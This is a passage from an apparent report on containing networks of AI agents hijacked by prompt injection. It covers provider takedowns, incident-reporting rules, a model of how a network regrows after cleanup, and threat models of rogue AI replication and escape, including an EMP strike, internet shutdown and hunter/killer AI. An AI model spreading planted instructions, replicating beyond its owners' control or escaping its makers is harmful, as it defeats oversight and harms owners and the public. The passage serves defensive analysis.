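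Contacting the owner would be safer. A model provider knows which account an agent uses and can warn the customer directly, whereas Shadowserver has to go through internet providers. In the Mirai trial, emails had no measurable effect, but customers responded when they lost most of their internet access. A model provider could similarly pause a hijacked agent until its owner had read a warning and checked the agent's memory. For agents with private models, defenders would still have to go through the internet provider.

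### Sharing evidence and coordinating the response

An organization could do for hijacked agents some of what Shadowserver does for botnets. It could collect planted texts, malicious skills and the addresses of boards, instead of the addresses of infected machines, and send each provider the items that concern its customers. The texts may contain private emails or passwords, so the organization would need rules on what to share. Europol could coordinate arrests and seizures as it did with Emotet, but the companies that run the models and boards would have to do much of the technical work.

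American agencies have begun to organize something similar for AI incidents in general. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) plans to set up a group where organizations can share what they learn. NIST also intends to revise its main guide to handling cyberattacks and may add a section on AI systems that malfunction or are misused. These plans came out of a workshop with more than 400 participants.

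The October guide, which NIST wrote with the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, asks companies to voluntarily report "SI control incidents", but hijacked agents don't fit the definition well. (SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI.) As National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains, the definition covers only actions that nobody told the agent to take. If an attacker directed the agent through prompt injection, the action counts as instructed. The case could still be an ordinary cybersecurity incident, which other rules cover. But an investigator may not know at first whether the agent was following planted text, and so may not know where to report the incident.

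The chief operating officer of Mitiga, which sells security services, criticizes this gap in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*. He also objects that the guide is written for AI developers, even though about half of the roughly 30 incidents that four developers disclosed between July and October affected someone else. OpenAI told Australia about a breach 84 days after it happened, and such a delay would be a serious problem if the agents were still spreading.

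Congress is considering a faster procedure. The AI Incident Reporting Act would give developers of the most advanced models seven days to report safety incidents and security breaches to the Commerce Department, according to Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026). The department would then have 48 hours to tell Congress about the most serious ones. This could speed up the response to incidents that developers notice, but a user or the owner of a board may be the first to notice a hijacking.

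### How quickly a network could grow back

Even a very successful operation may miss some agents. Suppose that a share s of the network survives and the number of hijacked agents doubles every d days. The network returns to its original size after

t = d × log<sub>2</sub>(1/s)

If 5 per cent survive, the network has to grow twentyfold to regain its original size. That takes about 4.3 doublings, or 4.3d days. The table gives other examples. All the figures are illustrative, since there is no reliable estimate of d for hijacked agents.

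| Share that survives | Doublings needed | If the number doubles daily | If it doubles weekly | If it doubles every 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.3 | 2.3 days | 16 days | 70 days |
| 5% | 4.3 | 4.3 days | 30 days | 130 days |
| 1% | 6.6 | 6.6 days | 47 days | 199 days |
| 0.1% | 10.0 | 10 days | 70 days | 299 days |

Slowing a network's regrowth can delay its return more than finding the last few agents. If the network doubles weekly, cutting the survivors from 5 per cent to 0.1 per cent lengthens its return to full size from 30 days to 70. If it doubles every 30 days instead, the return takes longer still, even with 5 per cent surviving. Defenders may therefore do better to block the planted text everywhere than to hunt for every remaining agent.

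Defenders could also repeat the cleanup. If the network doubles every week and they clean it weekly, they have to remove more than half of the agents each time to shrink it. If they wait four weeks, the network grows sixteenfold between cleanups, and they have to remove almost 94 per cent of the agents just to keep it from growing.

The formula assumes that new victims are always available. If the original network included every agent that the attack could hijack, the survivors would run out of new victims as they spread. Under the usual model of such growth, the network would recover to only about 51 per cent of its original size after 4.3d days. Growth would be slower still if owners fixed the weakness in the meantime.

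The spread may also die out. Suppose each hijacked agent posts a message that 20 others read before somebody deletes it. If 10 per cent of the readers obey, each hijacked agent recruits two more and the network grows. If better training or filters reduce that share to 4 per cent, each recruits 0.8 on average and the network shrinks. A filter can therefore prevent an outbreak without stopping every attack, as long as it brings the average below one.

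On Moltbook, agents checked for new posts every four hours. If every hijacked agent recruited one more at each check, a network reduced to 5 per cent of its size would recover fully in about 17 hours. This is an extreme case, since many agents would ignore the posts. The calculation also doesn't cover an attacker who rebuilds the network by planting new text himself. He might replace thousands of agents at once, as the Kelihos gang replaced bots by paying for new infections.

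### Optimists and pessimists

*To defend against malicious AI* (Nouri, August 2025) calls for AI systems that actively defend networks against malicious AI. George Kurtz, the head of CrowdStrike, compares his company's kill switch to an airbag, but he has a commercial interest in it. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* discusses a RAND paper that is hopeful about protecting essential infrastructure, even against an AI far more capable than people.

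Pessimists often have a different kind of threat in mind. METR published a threat model for "rogue replication" in November 2024, well before the incidents at OpenAI. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) cites this threat model and considers an AI that has spread worldwide and can survive without human maintenance. He examines three extreme responses and concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable.

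One method is to set off nuclear weapons above the atmosphere so that the electromagnetic pulse damages computers on the ground. Covering a tenth of the world's land with a strong pulse would take about 150 explosions. This could start a nuclear war, and the walls of data centres might protect the machines inside.

Another method is to shut down the internet. Computers use root servers to look up web domains, and nine of the twelve organizations that operate these servers are American. But a capable AI could use numerical addresses instead. Vermeer says a shutdown might contain the AI, but someone would still have to remove it. Hijacked agents that need a remote provider would stop during a shutdown, but they could resume when the connection returned because the planted text would still be there.

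Vermeer thinks AI tools have a better chance, though he calls them highly speculative. "Digital vermin" would spread by themselves and use up the computing power that the rogue AI needs. This tactic makes little sense against hijacked agents whose models run at a provider, since it would mainly burden the provider's other customers or the agents' owners. A "hunter/killer AI" would find the rogue AI on each machine and remove it. It could use whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to steal computing power. But a hunter/killer AI with enough freedom to win might also escape its makers' control, and restrictions that prevented this might make it too weak.

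Other RAND work describes gaps in preparation. Participants in Smith and colleagues' exercises wanted a plan to find, track and shut down compromised systems, and said the United States did not have one. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) finds no clear threshold for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. It also warns that openly released models are hard to monitor because anyone can modify them.

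Jason Rebholz of the security company Evoke Security takes a position between the two camps. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, he says a universal kill switch is "near impossible" today and compares it to shutting down the whole internet. But he thinks existing defences still work if each organization controls its own agents and keeps out other people's, although he expects attacks to come faster.

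His view seems to fit the evidence best for the hijacked agents people use now. Most of them need a provider, have an owner who can switch them off and spread only with help from the text they read. Vermeer's rogue AI has none of these weaknesses. The gap could narrow quickly, though. According to Cybernews, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned in 2026 that swarms of rogue agents could take over the internet within six to twelve months. Whether or not he is right about the date, defenders will lose their strongest method against any agent that can work using a model on a private machine.
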